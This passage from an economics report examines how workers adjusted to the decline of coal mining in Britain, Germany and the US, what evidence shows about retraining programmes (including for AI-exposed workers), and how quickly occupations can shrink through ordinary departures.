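The geographers Christina Beatty and Steve Fothergill made this kind of adjustment for the real coalfields. Times Higher Education reports their estimate that true male unemployment there could be 30 per cent, once they included hidden unemployment among the permanently sick, the early retired and men on government training schemes. The estimate depends on how many of these men would have worked if there had been jobs. Many former miners really were ill, but some had probably managed lighter duties at the pit that no new employer would offer, so they could be both sick and out of work because the pit closed.

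The English and Welsh coalfields also lost one in 11 working-age men to net out-migration between 1981 and 1991, and the pit villages lost one in nine. These figures include young men who went away to study or work and never came back, so some of the loss was of men who might otherwise have become miners. A 2002 study by Hollywood, which Rud and colleagues cite, found that laid-off miners were less likely to migrate for work than people from other specialised manual trades, such as metal manufacturing. Older and less educated miners were especially unlikely to move.

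New jobs were slow to replace those lost in mining. According to Channel 4, a Sheffield Hallam University study found that the coalfields lost 222,000 male mining jobs between 1981 and 2004 and gained 132,400 male jobs in other industries. The new jobs made up for 60 per cent of the losses, but younger men and newcomers could take them as easily as former miners could. *State of the Coalfields 2024* (2024) still found too few jobs and large numbers of people on out-of-work benefits. Someone who was 25 during the strike was 65 by then, so most of the people affected today must belong to later cohorts who never worked in a pit.

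### The Ruhr's long decline

German hard coal mining employed more than 600,000 people at its peak and then shrank for 60 years, according to *Lessons from Germany's hard coal mining phase-out* (Oei, Brauers and Herpich, 2020). About 500,000 of the miners worked in the Ruhr, an industrial region in western Germany (IAT, *Das Ende der Steinkohleförderung im Ruhrgebiet*, 2018). Imported coal and oil had become cheaper by the late 1950s. The last mine, Prosper-Haniel in the Ruhr city of Bottrop, closed in December 2018.

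World Resources Institute's *Germany* reports that in the early years most former miners in the Ruhr found work nearby in the metal industry, while others took early retirement or retrained. It helped that other employers in the region were still growing. Reitzenstein, Popp and colleagues (2022), in *Structural change in coal regions*, report that the Ruhr's total number of jobs stayed almost constant while it lost nearly 500,000 jobs in coal. They warn that other regions can't expect the same. In Lusatia, a rural mining area in eastern Germany, the rest of industry collapsed together with coal after reunification in 1990, and the region was still struggling 30 years later.

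Even in the Ruhr, some local areas could suffer while the total stayed constant. *Future Technology Hubs or Backwater?* (Janssen, Keller and colleagues, 2020) compares German areas with and without mine closures between 1975 and 2017. Closures also reduced employment in other industries, most of all in iron and steel, so miners who had moved to a steelworks in the 1960s could see their second industry decline too. Closures led to growth in computing and research jobs, but few miners can have been qualified for them, and only some of the mining regions did well.

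### An allowance until the pension

Germany's hard coal industry employed about 30,000 people by 2007. It had cut more than 50,000 jobs, or two-thirds of the total, since 1997 (DSK, the company that ran the mines). In 2007, Germany decided that coal subsidies would end in 2018. The *Steinkohlefinanzierungsgesetz* (2007) put this decision into law and continued to fund an adjustment allowance (*Anpassungsgeld*) for older miners. Underground workers could receive it if they were at least 50 when a closure or cutback cost them their job, and surface workers if they were at least 57. It lasted for up to five years, until they could draw a miners' pension. Federal money could cover no more than two-thirds of the cost.

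The long notice made the age limit much more generous than it looks. An underground miner who was 39 in 2007 turned 50 in 2018, when mining ended. People who lost their jobs as late as the end of 2022 could still get the allowance, so a miner kept on to clear up could have been as young as 35 when the law passed. Both would have been much too young if all the mines had closed in 2007. The government in effect kept the industry going until a large part of its workforce was old enough for early retirement.

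Younger miners needed other work. The federal and state governments, the unions and the coal companies agreed on a package that included moving some workers, retraining them and placing them in other jobs with decent pay, along with voluntary wage cuts (IEA's *Germany's closure of hard coal mines in the Ruhr and Saar regions*). While some mines stayed open, companies could also transfer a 35-year-old from a closing pit to one with vacancies left by early retirement, which delayed a change of occupation but did not prepare the miner for it. The industry was still taking in young people in 2007, eleven years before its end, when about 2,400 of its 30,000 employees were trainees.

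In its *Jahresbericht 2018 der Bergbehörden des Landes Nordrhein-Westfalen*, North Rhine-Westphalia's economics ministry (MWIDE NRW) called the workforce reduction socially acceptable. This is a fair description of how miners left, but judging how they fared afterwards would require records of their later work, income and health, like those researchers have used for Britain. Janssen and colleagues followed places and firms, so their results don't show whether retrained miners stayed in their new occupations.

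### What the slow closure cost

The allowance was fairly cheap. D-EITI's *Economic importance of the extractive industry* puts federal payments at €38.6 million in 2023 and €26.5 million in 2024, when only the last recipients remained. Since the federal share can't exceed two-thirds, the total for 2023 was at least €57.9 million.

In principle, Germany could have saved money by closing its coal mines at once and paying every miner for lost earnings. The 2007 law set aside up to €13.9 billion of federal money for 2009–2019, mostly to cover the gap between the cost of German coal and the price of imports, and to pay for closures. That is about €460,000 for each of the 30,000 people employed in 2007, before counting the allowance. Even after adjusting for inflation, this is more than twice the largest estimate of the average British miner's loss, about £100,000 in 2000 prices.

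That comparison leaves out the other people who depended on the mines. DSK placed orders worth €2.4 billion with 4,500 suppliers, in cities where unemployment was already about 16 per cent. A sudden closure would have put many of those suppliers' employees in competition with the miners for the same few jobs.

Oei (2020) estimates that Germany spent at least €330 billion on direct and indirect support for hard coal over the industry's whole decline. For most of that time the support was meant to preserve the industry, and only later to ease its closure. Reitzenstein and colleagues argue that the early subsidies held back new industries and so deprived later generations of jobs. If they are right, older miners gained security partly at the expense of young people in the same towns.

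### Coal workers since 2011

In the United States, a second steep decline began after 2011, mainly because natural gas had become cheaper. Colmer, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Transitional Costs and the Decline of Coal*, used tax and census records to follow everyone whose main earnings came from coal mining in any year from 2005 to 2021. Employment fell from about 99,000 in 2011 to less than half that ten years later. Krause (2025), in *Adjusting to the Energy Transition*, reports that employment in Appalachia halved in five years.

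About 218,000 people worked in the industry at some point during those 17 years, more than half of them for fewer than five years. To measure the effect on established workers, Colmer and colleagues compared 29,500 people who had worked full-time in coal every year from 2007 to 2011 with about 123,000 other full-time workers, using statistical controls for differences between the groups. All were born between 1955 and 1985, so none had reached 65 by the end of the comparison in 2019.

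From 2012 to 2019 the coal workers lost earnings equal to 1.6 years of their previous pay. They worked a third of a year less than the comparison group and earned 17 per cent less in each year they worked. Lower pay therefore accounts for roughly four-fifths of the loss, although, as Colmer and colleagues point out, time without work mattered more here than in earlier studies of industries spread across the country.

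The coal workers stayed in the industry at least as long as comparable workers did, but they earned 12 to 16 per cent less there and 30 per cent less in years when they worked outside coal. Among all coal workers in the same age range, 33 per cent were most often without a recorded job in their years outside the industry, while 10 per cent were most often in construction and 9 per cent in manufacturing. Those years include time before a person first entered mining, and the records leave out self-employment, so the 33 per cent figure does not measure how many miners became unemployed.

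A shortage of local work may explain only part of the losses. In the most coal-dependent 1 per cent of American coal counties, more than a third of all jobs were in mining. *Trapped or Transferred* (2026) adds that a few employers set pay in such places, so specialised workers have little bargaining power. But Colmer and colleagues found little evidence that workers who moved to another region recovered what they had lost. The full-time coal workers had earned an average of $92,000 in 2011, about $15,000 more than the comparison group, although only 7 per cent of them had a college degree, compared with 38 per cent of that group. A miner without a degree would have trouble matching that pay even in a city.

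Moving may still help the region, even if it doesn't help the person who moves. Kraynak (2025), in *The Local Economic and Welfare Consequences of Demand Shocks for Coal Country*, found that fewer people moved into American coal regions when power stations bought less coal. This affects the local workforce much as cohort replacement does.

Germany's current phase-out of coal-fired electricity has affected power station workers more than miners. Triantafyllou (2026), in *Earnings lost in the green transition*, found that the phase-out lowered annual earnings by 8.6 per cent and days in work by 5.4 per cent, almost entirely among people in electricity generation. These workers can receive an adjustment allowance. In 2025 the government told the Bundestag that it needed to commit an extra €22 million to keep granting the allowance.

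### Speed and ways out of work

The next table compares the declines. The yearly rates are averages, and the sources define the coal workforce in slightly different ways.

| | Fall in coal employment | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1957–2007 | 95% | 6% |
| United States, 2011–21 | Just over 50% | 7% |
| United States, 1950–60 | 63% | 10% |
| Germany, 1997–2007 | About two-thirds | 10% |
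| Britain, 1980–94 | About 90% | 15% |

Between 1997 and 2007, Germany's coal industry shrank about as fast as America's had in the 1950s, and faster than America's has since 2011, although Germany is often treated as the model of a slow decline. The German decline caused less hardship because older miners could retire with an income and younger ones could move into their jobs. The speed of a decline matters less when the state pays a large part of the workforce to retire, and it would have mattered more in Germany if most miners had been around 30.

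All three countries moved many older miners out of the workforce. NewClimate Institute (2022) found that early retirement was one of the main tools in European coal regions, in both sudden and planned closures. Support for workers there limited the rise in poverty and unemployment but mostly failed to get people into secure jobs.

In the United States, disability insurance partly filled the same role. It pays people whose health prevents them from doing substantial work, and established coal workers received significantly more from it than the comparison group. It is a poor substitute for a planned scheme because a healthy 52-year-old miner gets nothing, and someone who qualifies risks losing the benefit by going back to work.

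The German allowance can hide unemployment too. A 50-year-old who received it but would have taken a decent job, had there been one, was missing from the unemployment figures, like a Yorkshire miner on sickness benefit. To estimate how much unemployment either benefit hid, researchers would need to know how many men of the same age and health were working in places with plenty of jobs. But the German miner knew years in advance when the allowance would start and that a pension would follow, whereas the Yorkshire miner had to lose his job and then convince a doctor that he was too ill to do another.

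## Whether retraining programmes move workers into new occupations

Formal retraining played only a small part in most of these declines. Many printers learned the Linotype because their union arranged the training, but state-run courses could account for only about a third of the additional departures from declining occupations in Sweden. Retraining may be rare because it fails, in which case displaced workers would do better with income support. It may instead be rare because governments and employers have seldom offered good courses, and governments could then pay for more of them.

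A typist who enrols in a course for nursing assistants may drop out, finish but never find work as one, or get the job and earn less than she would have earned in a shop. Dropping out is common. Three years after enrolling at American community colleges in the 2000s, fewer than half of students had earned a qualification, moved to a four-year institution or stayed enrolled. Park (2011), in *Does Occupational Training by the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program Really Help Reemployment?*, judged courses by whether trainees found work in the occupation they had trained for. This measure includes people who would have got the same job anyway, so researchers also need to compare trainees' earnings with those of similar people who did not train.

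### How few people get a course

The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) funds most federal job-search help and training in the United States. *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) examined about 23 million periods of participation from 2016 to 2023. Only 4.5 per cent included formal training, and most of the rest involved lighter help such as job matching or careers advice.

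Many of the 95 per cent who didn't get a course came only for help finding a job, so they weren't refused training. In the two streams for low-income adults and dislocated workers, about 200,000 of the 500,000 participants each year receive training vouchers. But the vouchers cost only about $500 million in total, or $2,500 per trainee. The National Academies' *Retraining workers for the age of AI* puts US spending on training, job-search help and similar policies at about 0.1 per cent of GDP, the second-lowest share in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

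Among participants with usable records, 27 per cent returned to their old occupation and 45 per cent to their old industry. Most people therefore changed occupation, usually without a course, though only about 1 per cent of the records give an occupation both before and after. People who did train often moved into very different work. Before training, their most common occupations were customer service representative and cashier; afterwards, 16.1 per cent were truck drivers and 10 per cent were registered or practical nurses. But only 39 per cent of trainees moved to work with fewer routine mental tasks, and 29 per cent to work with fewer routine manual tasks. Jacobs and Canedy conclude that the system rarely moves people into jobs that are harder to automate.

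### Average results in randomised trials

People who sign up for training may be more determined than those who don't, and might have done better without it. A randomised trial avoids this problem by choosing at random which applicants get a place. Jacobs and Canedy report that earlier trials of public programmes found no statistically significant gains in employment or earnings, and that ten-year evaluations suggest the federal training streams did not improve outcomes either.

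The AI company Anthropic's *Reviewing the evidence on worker retraining programs* summarises a more favourable review by the independent researcher David Roodman and Anthropic's Maxim Massenkoff. The review combines 56 randomised US studies. On average, the offer of a place raised employment by two to three percentage points and earnings by about $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000. The government recovered more than half of its spending through higher tax receipts and lower benefit payments, and the programmes roughly broke even overall. These figures measure the effect of being offered a place, so they understate the effect of attending if many people decline the offer or if people in the control group find a similar course elsewhere.

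Trainees also lose pay while they study. Leung and Pei (2023) compared unemployed people in Ohio who enrolled in further education with similar people who did not. Those who enrolled earned less for two years, then about 6 per cent more in the third and fourth years. At that rate, someone who gave up half a year's pay to study would need more than eight years to recover it. Nearly 88,000 Ohioans who lost their jobs between 2004 and 2011 enrolled at public colleges, compared with 27,000 who trained through the federal programme that preceded WIOA.

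### Courses with employers attached

A small group of "sector programmes" has done much better than average. They train people for a growing industry, work with its employers and place trainees directly in jobs there. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2020) found in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* that the gains came from moving people into better-paid industries and occupations, not only from getting more of them into work. Of the training evidence, this comes closest to showing that a course can cause people to change occupation.

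*Experimentally Validated Digital Twins* (Chetty, Fogel and colleagues, 2026) brings together 37 randomised trials of 24 American employment programmes. The table gives three of its results, along with longer-term results for Project QUEST, a Texas programme for low-income adults, from Arnold Ventures' *Long term 9 and 11 year earnings impacts*.

| Programme | Participants | Gain in yearly earnings |
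|---|---|---|
| Year Up United | Disadvantaged young adults | $9,627 in years 2–5 |
| Per Scholas, New York | Unemployed and underemployed adults | $8,747 in years 2–5 |
| Project QUEST | Low-income adults | $5,726 in year 9, $4,616 in year 11 |
| Los Angeles Paid Work Experience | Welfare recipients | $2,004 in years 2–5 |

Year Up United combines five months of full-time classes with a six-month internship, and Per Scholas teaches information technology for 15 weeks. The Los Angeles programme provides a subsidised job instead of a course.

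Chetty and colleagues also estimated Year Up United's effects in places and years without a trial. They used tax records to predict what each trainee would have earned without the programme, and found this method about as accurate as a typical trial. Trainees gained an average of $3,040 a year where fewer than 31 per cent got full-time jobs in the target industry within four months of finishing, and $10,163 where at least 80 per cent did. The curriculum was much the same everywhere, so placement probably matters a lot. But people who drop out count as not placed, so the measure also reflects completion, and cities with high placement rates may simply have had more good jobs.

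The gains lasted after trainees left their first employer. Five years after enrolling, 90 per cent of participants had changed jobs, and this group still earned $5,762 a year more than predicted.

These results show that retraining can work, but good programmes are hard to copy. In one city, Year Up United's effect rose from $3,781 for people who enrolled in 2007 to $13,247 for those who enrolled in 2022, while in another it stayed at about $6,800. MDRC's *Employment and Earnings Effects of the WorkAdvance Demonstration After Seven Years* reports on a trial of one sector model with several providers and concludes that not every such programme raises employment and earnings. Roodman and Massenkoff found that attempts to replicate the best programmes have often failed.

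The participants also had little in common with most incumbents in a declining occupation. Per Scholas trainees had earned an average of $13,806 in the previous year, and many Year Up United participants were just starting work. An extra $9,000 a year would be a large raise for a young cashier, but it would not restore the pay of an American coal miner who had earned $92,000. Sector programmes also screen applicants, so even a perfect trial can't measure their effect on the people they turn away.

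### Workers displaced by imports or injury

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) provides better evidence on established workers. This American programme offered training and extended unemployment benefits to people who had lost jobs to foreign competition. A government investigator decided whether trade had caused each group's job losses, and some investigators approved more cases than others. *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) uses the near-random assignment of cases to compare workers who got lenient investigators with those who got strict ones.

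After ten years, approved workers had earned about $50,000 more in total, but by then they were no longer earning more per year. In the hardest-hit regions, they were also more likely to change industry and to move to places with better jobs. The estimate combines the effects of training and longer benefits. It also applies only to borderline cases, where a strict and a lenient investigator would have disagreed.

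In *Changing Tracks*, Humlum, Munch and Plato (2025) studied Danish workers whose injuries at work had reduced their physical abilities. They estimated the effect of a degree by comparing workers whose vocational qualifications gave them access to a related degree with workers who had no such access. The degree moved injured workers from disability benefits into full-time jobs that paid 25 per cent more than they had earned before the accident. Without a degree, these workers ended up entirely on disability benefits.

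The courses were three- or four-year bachelor's degrees, almost free, and injured workers received a basic income while studying, according to the American Economic Association. Humlum and colleagues calculate that the subsidies paid for themselves four times over. That return depends heavily on what the workers would have done without retraining, because a degree that keeps someone off disability benefits for 20 years saves the state far more than one that helps a dismissed clerk who would soon have found another job.

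An injury also does not reduce demand for the worker's trade. A bricklayer who can no longer lift bricks still knows how buildings are constructed, and a degree can add to that knowledge. By contrast, typesetters' knowledge had lost much of its value by the time newspapers finished computerising. The Danish results therefore apply best to workers whose knowledge remains useful in a related occupation.

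### Whether age rules retraining out

Jacobs and Canedy scored each participant's change in pay and in routine work, and counted any improvement in the combined score as a success. The success rate was 65 per cent at ages 20 to 24, 56 per cent at 40 to 44 and 47 per cent at 60 to 64. These figures exclude people who never found work, so the real gap between age groups is probably wider. They also cover everyone in the system, most of whom had no training, and lack a comparison group. They show that older people recovered less well, but this could be true even if courses helped all ages equally.

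Having fewer working years left matters most when a course adds little to earnings. At the average gain of $1,000 a year, a trainee needs 13 years to recover a cost of $13,000, and so would have to start by 52 to recover it by 65. If the gain were $5,000 a year, a 60-year-old could recover the same cost in under three years. Pessimism about retraining older workers therefore partly reflects the small gains from ordinary courses. Humlum and colleagues found that too few injured workers retrained, especially in middle age, even though the degrees took years to complete. Their results still give little reason to start a four-year degree at 61.

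Older workers may be better off with wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone takes a lower-paid job. TAA included such a scheme, and Jacobs and Canedy cite evidence that it may have raised employment and long-term earnings.

### Workers whose old jobs were exposed to AI

*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) bases its main measure of exposure on ratings of about 2,000 work activities. Raters answered 23 questions about how well machine learning could do each activity, scoring it from 1 to 5. An occupation's exposure is its average score, with more weight on the activities that matter most in the job. Hyman and colleagues called an occupation highly exposed if it scored above the median of 3.46. They classified both the jobs people had left and the jobs they were training for. Customer service representatives, cashiers and office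 clerks were among the most exposed, and movers and packagers were among the least, as the Harvard Gazette (2025) reports.

The researchers then matched each of 108,215 periods of federally funded training with someone who had received only job-search help. Both people had left the same broad group of occupations, with similar exposure, and finished in the same year. The researchers also matched them as closely as possible on age, sex, education, location and other characteristics. Over the next nine months, trainees from highly exposed occupations earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches, or roughly 14 per cent. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained about a third more.

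People who trained for highly exposed occupations gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29 per cent less than the average for trainees leaving exposed work. This suggests that exposed workers do better by training for less exposed occupations. In a revised version with data to 2024, Hyman and colleagues also find that the gain for workers from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24, mainly because these workers moved into less exposed jobs.

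A gain of $1,470 a quarter is almost six times the average in the randomised trials, which suggests that selection accounts for part of it. Caseworkers must approve training. Hyman and colleagues think this makes the choice of trainees more random, but a caseworker could equally pick the most promising applicants. The main results also cover only people with earnings in all six quarters and complete occupation codes, which left about 6 per cent of the original training records. The researchers report that including people without earnings hardly changes the result.

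Trainees and their matches had earned similar amounts in the three quarters before the programme, even though the researchers had not matched them on pay, which supports the study. But three quarters is a short earnings history. When Chetty and colleagues checked their own predictions against trials, predictions based only on work history were typically wrong by about $3,800 a year, even with up to five years of earnings data. Adding demographic and residential information reduced the error to about $1,700.

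Hyman and colleagues also estimate that 25 to 40 per cent of occupations are "AI retrainable", meaning that people leaving them can train for better-paid work with more exposure to AI. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because only 26 to 28 per cent of individual trainees did at least as well as the worker they were matched with on both pay and exposure. About a quarter would do so by chance if training had no effect and the two measures were unrelated.

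The scores also measure what a machine could do, whether or not an employer had used one. Most of the data predate ChatGPT, so the study shows how clerks and cashiers fared after training, regardless of why they lost their jobs. It provides little evidence about lawyers or programmers, who seldom use this training system.

### If millions enrolled at once

About 1.1 million Americans a year lost long-held jobs in 2023–25. Training all of them at the average cost in the trials would take about $14 billion a year, nearly 30 times what the federal vouchers cost now. The government could afford this, since it spends $25 billion a year on Pell Grants for college students, but finding enough jobs for the people it trained would be harder.

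Trials can make a course look useful even when it creates no additional employment. Suppose a town has 20 vacancies for technicians and 100 applicants, 50 of whom are randomly chosen to take a course. If 16 trained and 4 untrained applicants get the jobs, the trial will show that the course raised the chance of getting one by 24 percentage points, even though the town would have had 20 new technicians without it. The town gains only if some vacancies would otherwise have stayed empty. Chetty and colleagues assume that one person's training does not affect another's earnings, which is reasonable for a programme with a few hundred places but not for one with millions. *Too fast to adjust* (2026) models related limits on adjustment.

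Trainees could quickly crowd the occupations they enter, because they concentrate in a few. If a million people trained each year and chose occupations in the same proportions as recent trainees, about 160,000 a year would become truck drivers, and self-driving vehicles may shrink that occupation too.

The state of the economy also affects how well retraining works, though the evidence conflicts on how. Hyman and colleagues found the largest gains in years when employers were short of workers, which would suggest that retraining helps less when many people lose their jobs at once. But a 2018 review of more than 200 evaluations by David Card, Jochen Kluve and Andrea Weber suggested that such programmes work better when jobs are scarce. Even if a course gives trainees a larger advantage over other applicants in a slump, they may be taking jobs that those applicants would have got.

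Roodman and Massenkoff conclude that existing programmes would probably fall short if AI displaced many workers. They recommend rapidly expanding one leading programme for a specific group of workers and measuring the results. The Roosevelt Institute (2020) warns that trials alone can't show which programmes will work on a larger scale. Expanding the programme in randomly chosen towns could provide some of the missing evidence if researchers tracked all jobseekers in those towns and the others, including people who never enrolled.

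## What limits the speed of adjustment

Retraining millions of people would take years, so it matters how far an occupation can shrink through departures that happen anyway. The calculation is simple if employers stop hiring and the same share of workers leaves each year. An occupation that starts with *N* workers and has a separation rate of *s* shrinks to

*size after t years = N × (1 − s)ᵗ*

| Separation rate | Years to halve | Workers left after three years |
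|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 27 | 92.7% |
| 10% | 6.6 | 72.9% |
| 40% | 1.4 | 21.6% |

A rate of 2.5 per cent is about what retirement alone would produce if careers lasted 40 years, and 40 per cent was the highest rate AT&T's managers reported for telephone operators. Retirement shrinks an occupation a little faster than the formula suggests. If ages are evenly spread, the same number of people retire each year even as the workforce shrinks, so the occupation halves in 20 years instead of 27. But retirement still removes only 7.5 per cent of the original workers in three years, and it can't remove much more in that time unless the workforce is unusually old.

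Suppose employers want to halve an occupation in three years and 10 per cent of workers leave each year of their own accord. After three years, 72.9 per cent of the original workforce remains, so another 22.9 per cent must leave in some other way, usually through dismissal or a pay-off. This is a minimum, because it assumes that employers keep all their surplus workers until the last day. If they make all the dismissals at the start, they have to dismiss 31.4 per cent, some of whom would have left anyway. Employers could avoid dismissals only if 20.6 per cent of workers left of their own accord each year.

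### Official rates for three occupations

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects how many openings each occupation will have. As Wolf and Lockard explain, openings equal separations plus the net change in employment, so in a declining occupation

*separations = openings + jobs lost*

The table applies this to three large American office and sales occupations. Employment figures come from BLS's *Occupations with the largest job declines*. Openings for customer service representatives come from Contact Center Pipeline (2025), a trade magazine, and those for the other two occupations come from *Job outlook* on Singulariki, a website that republishes BLS data. The rates are approximate because the openings are for 2024–34 and the employment figures are for 2025–35.

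| | Average employment | Openings per year | Jobs lost per year | Separation rate | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 3,006,000 | 542,600 | 20,100 | 18.7% | 3.3 |
| Customer service representatives | 2,595,000 | 341,700 | 14,200 | 13.7% | 4.7 |
| General office clerks | 2,522,000 | 282,400 | 15,600 | 11.8% | 5.5 |

If these rates held and hiring stopped, employers could almost halve the number of cashiers in three years without dismissing anyone. To halve the other two occupations, they would still have to remove about 14 per cent of customer service representatives and 19 per cent of office clerks. Halving all three would mean removing about 980,000 people. For comparison, 3.3 million Americans in all occupations lost long-held jobs between 2023 and 2025.

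The official forecasts are much milder, with BLS expecting each of these occupations to shrink by only 5 to 7 per cent in ten years. But BLS assumes that technology advances at its historical pace and that the economy returns to full employment. In its *Employment Projections* (2026), it warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than before. We therefore can't use these forecasts to judge whether ordinary departures would keep up with rapid automation.

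The openings figures also don't separate people who leave the labour force from people who switch occupation. Across all occupations, the projected rates for 2016–26 were 4.7 per cent for leaving the labour force and 6.4 per cent for switching. If customer service representatives leave in the same proportions, about 5.8 per cent leave the labour force each year and 7.9 per cent switch. If nobody switched, the occupation would take nearly 12 years to halve instead of 4.7.

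The official rate leaves out moves within a broad group of occupations. According to BLS's *Occupational Separations Methodology Frequently Asked Questions*, it also leaves out absences from the labour force of less than four months. It therefore understates how quickly people leave any single office job. It may be the right rate, though, if AI reduces demand for office jobs in general, since moving from one office job to another would not reduce the total surplus of workers.

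### One employer and a whole occupation

An employer judging by its own staff turnover may expect to shrink much faster than this. An average of 3.3 per cent of American workers left their jobs each month in 2025, or about 40 per cent over a year, according to BLS's *Annual average total separations rates by industry and region*. Many of those were dismissals, but BLS reports that quits made up 62 per cent of separations in 2024, so a typical employer could expect about a quarter of its staff to resign in a year. At that rate, a call centre that stopped hiring would lose half its staff in about two and a half years.

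Many people who resign from one call centre go to another. In 2018 Americans left 66.1 million jobs, but the BLS estimated that only 18.9 million workers a year leave their occupation. If every call centre stops hiring at once, their staff can no longer move between them, and turnover falls towards the much lower rate at which people leave the occupation. Morse operators had this problem once stockbrokers, as well as news agencies, adopted the new machines.

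### Why departures slow down

Even within one occupation, the rate at which workers leave changes with the economy. BLS estimates its exit and transfer rates from ten years of data, partly to smooth out booms and slumps, so they don't show how quickly workers leave when jobs are scarce. In 2024, hiring and job openings fell, and American workers quit 5.0 million fewer jobs than in 2023. In July 2026 they quit 3.1 million, slightly below the 2024 monthly average, according to BLS's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover* (2026).

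IBM's voluntary attrition in the United States fell from a typical 7 per cent a year to under 2 per cent, its lowest in 30 years, according to the business publication Reworked. Voluntary departures would halve a workforce in under ten years at the higher rate, but would take 34 years at 2 per cent. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said that the company hires less when fewer people leave. If many companies do the same, workers have fewer vacancies to move to, and even fewer quit.

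However, a decline in one occupation can make people leave it faster. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search website, found that attrition tends to be higher in occupations with weaker demand and lower pay. This is compatible with the IBM example, because a cashier whose prospects worsen has more reason to leave but can do so only if somebody else is hiring. We should expect departures to speed up when one occupation declines in a healthy labour market, and slow down when many decline together.

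The workers who remain also get older. O'Bar (2019), in *What's behind occupational separations?*, used the BLS models to estimate how the chances of leaving would change with age for a woman with a bachelor's degree and a full-time healthcare job. The last column adds the two estimates.

| Age | Leaves the labour force in a year | Switches occupation in a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 2.6% | 5.6% | 8.2% |
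| 30–34 | 1.7% | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 40–44 | 1.1% | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| 50–54 | 1.3% | 1.6% | 2.9% |
| 60–64 | 5.4% | 1.2% | 6.6% |

In the model, transfers to other occupations fall with age in every occupation, though their levels differ. Departures are therefore lowest among workers in their forties and early fifties, who are not yet near retirement. An occupation that stops hiring should shrink quickly at first as young workers leave, then slowly for a decade or more, until the remaining workers approach retirement.

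The departure rate would fall even without ageing if, as among telephone operators, some people stay only briefly and others make a career of the job. Suppose that an occupation of 1,000 workers has 250 short-stayers, 28 per cent of whom leave each year, and 750 others, 4 per cent of whom leave each year. The overall departure rate starts at 10 per cent and falls as the short-stayers leave. Halving the occupation then takes more than ten years, instead of the 6.6 it would take at a constant 10 per cent.

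Of the ways people leave an occupation, switching to another is the most likely to slow in a broad decline. BLS projects that the office and administrative group as a whole, which employs about 19 million people, will lose 752,100 jobs by 2035, and that sales jobs will also decline. If AI halved office employment in three years and people kept leaving at the average rate for all occupations, those departures would fall about 3.8 million short of the reduction. Maintaining that rate would also require 1.2 million office workers a year to find work in other groups, competing with people who would normally have taken office jobs.

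### Two ways for an economy to adjust

How many incumbents can switch also depends on whether the growing occupations use skills they already have. In the model in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024), this overlap in skills determines how fast the whole economy adjusts.

The model has two technologies, and each worker is better at using one than the other. Workers choose whichever pays them more. Suppose a clerk earns 100 with the old technology and could earn 90 with the new one. If an innovation raises pay with the new technology by 20 per cent, the clerk could earn 108 and moves. A second clerk, whose potential pay with the new technology rises from 50 to 60, stays. If most incumbents are like the second clerk, skill specificity is strong and few people move.

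Young people choose their skills before they start work, so they can prepare for the new technology. In the model, their choice depends on *q*, the present value of the extra pay they can expect from the new technology over their careers. When skills are highly specific, few incumbents move, so the new technology remains short of workers and its pay advantage lasts longer. This raises *q*, and more young people learn the new skills.

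When skills are specific to an occupation, pay in the growing occupation rises quickly after an innovation, but employment there rises only as new cohorts enter the workforce and older ones leave. With 40-year careers, incumbents still make up half of the workforce 20 years after the innovation. If skills transfer easily, many incumbents move at once, so the pay gap closes sooner and young people have less reason to choose different occupations from their elders.

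### Manufacturing after 1900 and computers after 1980

To test this, Adão and colleagues compared two periods in the United States. From 1900 to 1940, electricity and assembly lines raised demand for occupations such as machinists and toolmakers. From 1980 to 2019, information and communication technology (ICT) raised demand for scientists, managers and instructors. They estimated

*change in the logarithm of employment = β × exposure + constant + error*

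For the early period, an occupation's exposure is the share of its workers in manufacturing. For the later period, it is the share of costs that its workers' industries spent on ICT. The data cover men aged 16 to 64.

| | Manufacturing, 1900–40 | ICT, 1980–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra employment growth for one standard deviation of exposure | About 20% | About 10% |
| When employment responded | By 1920 | After 2000 |
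| Relative pay | Little change by 1930 | Rose in 1980–90 |
| Response of men aged 16–29 compared with men aged 30–64 | 21% larger | 124% larger |

The article gives the two growth figures as 0.2 and 0.1 per cent, but they are log differences, so they correspond to roughly 20 and 10 per cent. The early pay figures come from national manufacturing statistics, not from the census.

In the ICT period, pay in the exposed occupations rose in the 1980s and employment followed about two decades later. This order is good evidence for the model, because pay and employment should both have risen slowly if computers had simply spread slowly. The delay suggests that employers wanted more qualified workers than yet existed. An earlier version of the study, *Technological Transitions with Skill Heterogeneity Across Generations*, also found that recent innovations strongly affected the training of younger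 generations but only weakly affected that of older ones.

Adão and colleagues scored occupations by how much manual, routine and cognitive work they involve, and measured the distance between those scores. Occupations that used more ICT tended to differ more from the rest of the economy, but manufacturing occupations did not. Among ICT occupations, those one standard deviation more distant had an employment response about three-fifths smaller and a larger rise in pay. The employment result is imprecise, and the scores for 1900 rely on much later job descriptions. Scores for only three kinds of task also miss much of what separated a farm labourer from a toolmaker.

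If younger men's response was 124 per cent larger than older men's, the best estimate for older men is about 45 per cent of the younger men's response. The older men's response was too small to distinguish from zero, but that does not establish the researchers' conclusion that younger workers accounted for the entire move into ICT occupations.

The age groups are also an imperfect guide to incumbents, because nearly all the men aged 30 to 64 in 2019 were under 28 in 1980. A separate calculation that follows cohorts is more convincing. In it, differences between cohorts account for all of the shift towards ICT occupations, while changes that affected every cohort account for almost all of the earlier shift towards manufacturing.

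Adão and colleagues' model can reproduce both periods when they change only how readily incumbents respond to pay. They set that response to zero for ICT because older men had hardly moved, so the model's fit for older men is not independent evidence. Its fit for the timing of pay and employment is more informative. In the model, a strong response by incumbents would eliminate a third of the welfare loss from slow adjustment.

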